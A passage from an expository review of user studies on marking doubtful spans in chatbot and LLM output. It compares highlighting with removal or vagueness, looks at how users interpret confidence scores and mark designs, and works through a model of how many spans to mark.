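If people handle marks badly, it may be better to leave doubtful text out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared marking doubtful text with leaving it out, in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each participant read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could follow a link to the Wikipedia article to check.

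| Treatment of the text | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 66% |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 78% |
| Doubtful facts removed | 86% |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 90% |

Highlighting the doubtful facts gave significantly worse results than removing them or making them vague. It also gave worse results than leaving the text unchanged, but that difference was not significant. Participants opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of the biographies with doubtful facts highlighted and 58% of the unchanged ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

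The comparison gives removal an advantage because human annotators had already identified the wrong facts. Every "doubtful" fact was false, so removing it lost nothing. The rule for a single span would leave such facts out too. A realistic program would also remove some correct facts, and Do and Geyer acknowledge that removal could lose valuable information.

The result is more encouraging for making a span less specific, as in replacing "on 14 May" with "in May". Readers did not rate the vague biographies as less complete or coherent than the originals. But they knew almost nothing about the people described, so they may not have noticed what was missing. The researchers had also corrected the vague wording by hand.

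### What "confidence" means to users

A mark or score can also fail because people misunderstand it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a survey and an experiment to study indicators of whether a chatbot's answer is factual. These indicators applied to whole answers, but marked spans are likely to have the same problems of interpretation.

In interviews, eight regular users of AI tools gave several meanings for a confidence score. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

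Someone who reads 85% as the chance of being right may still check an important answer, while someone who reads it as a sign that checks are complete has little reason to. Some programmers in the earlier study similarly misread highlights. They thought a highlight marked a known mistake and wondered why the system had shown them the code anyway.

The survey covered 1,000 adults in the United States who used AI at least once a month. About 95% reported verifying some but not all of the answers, and 39% said that high stakes prompted them to check. They mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot provided, and seldom asked it for a confidence rating. These are reports of what people believe they do. More people considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) than about any other topic, while only 42% thought so for role-play and games.

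Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, with source icons, or with a sign of high or low confidence. The sign was a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence accompanying the source icons. High and low confidence were assigned at random, so the signs were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

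Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a sign of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 for both high-confidence signs and right answers, and 3.62 for both low-confidence signs and wrong answers. Changing the sign from low to high confidence therefore raised ratings about as much as changing the answer from wrong to right, and both effects were small.

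The differences in trust between types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This doesn't count much against indicators, because readers who already know whether an answer is correct don't need them. In ordinary use, people have to decide whether to check an answer before they know if it is correct, and the experiment did not measure that decision. It used a single static screenshot, so participants could not open a source or act on the answer.

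Learning the truth did affect how people felt about misleading indicators. Trust fell sharply when an answer turned out to be wrong, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer shown with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that indicators should err on the side of low confidence. For marked spans, that would mean asserting less and marking more, which has a drawback if people tire of the marks.

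### How marks should look

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared six designs in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Some designs coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, some highlighted only the doubtful parts, and some added a number to every part. The marking was done either by phrase or by single term. Participants saw the answer next to a reliable source and rated how easy the answer was to check, from 1 to 7.

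| Design | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| All phrases coloured | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Doubtful phrases highlighted | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Numbers on phrases | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| All terms coloured | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Doubtful terms highlighted | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Numbers on terms | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Marking single terms helped in the first experiment but not in the second, where checking felt harder when every term was coloured or numbered. The answer in the first experiment had 10 annotated terms, and the two answers in the second had 17 and 39. Do and colleagues suggest that the larger number of marks overwhelmed people. Marking phrases was a safer choice, and participants in the second experiment preferred colouring every phrase to every other design.

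When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed programmers alternative ways to display uncertainty, most disliked a single score for the whole solution because it did not help them find errors. They also objected to exact probabilities, which they had no time to interpret. Several liked shading of different strengths, and some wanted a slider to control how much the program highlighted. When the model's uncertainty was very high, they preferred no suggestion.

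The preference for colouring every phrase is a problem if the colours come from agreement among samples. A mistake repeated in every sample would be green, which looks like a stronger endorsement than plain text. The colours in Do and colleagues' experiments were reliable because they came from comparisons with correct information. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the SpanUQ probe, warn that even a partly highlighted answer may lead readers to assume that someone has checked the rest. They advise developers to state that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and to avoid designs that make unmarked text look verified.

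People may like a design because it makes checking feel unnecessary, so ratings of ease and trust cannot show which design helps them find the most errors.

### Too many marks or too few

A program that marks more spans will catch more errors, but it will also mark more correct text, and users may learn to ignore the marks. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said there were so many highlights based on generation probability that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

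Suppose a report has 60 doubtful spans, of which 20 have a 50% chance of being right and 40 have a 68% chance. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the program should mark every span with a chance between 30% and 70%, so it should mark all 60. The table compares this with marking only the 20 most doubtful spans and asserting the others. A user who ignores a mark treats the span as asserted, so it scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong.

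| Spans marked | Total value if the user checks every mark | Total value if the user ignores half |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| The 20 most doubtful | 18.4 | 16.4 |

If the user ignores half the marks however many there are, marking all 60 is still slightly better. The threshold for asserting a span stays at 0.7, because an ignored mark has the same result as no mark. But the threshold for leaving a span out rises from 0.30 to 0.43. A span with a 40% chance of being right is worth 0.10 if the user checks the mark and −0.20 if the user ignores it. The average is −0.05, so the program should now leave the span out.

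The answer changes if the user ignores marks because there are too many. If they would check all 20 marks but only half of 60, the program should mark 20, since 18.4 is more than 16.8. The threshold for asserting must then fall below 0.68. Marking the other 40 spans adds at most 0.02 each, too little to make up for the missed checks on the 20 spans where a check is worth much more.

False assurance, by contrast, raises the threshold for asserting. If marks elsewhere in the report make readers less likely to notice an unmarked mistake, each such mistake does more harm. Raising its penalty from 1 to 1.5 would raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, so the program should mark more spans.

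A developer therefore needs to know how quickly users tire of marks and how much less carefully they read the unmarked text. An experiment could measure both by planting errors in a text and varying the number of marks around them. If people miss an unmarked error more often when other parts of the text are marked than when nothing is, the marks are creating false assurance.
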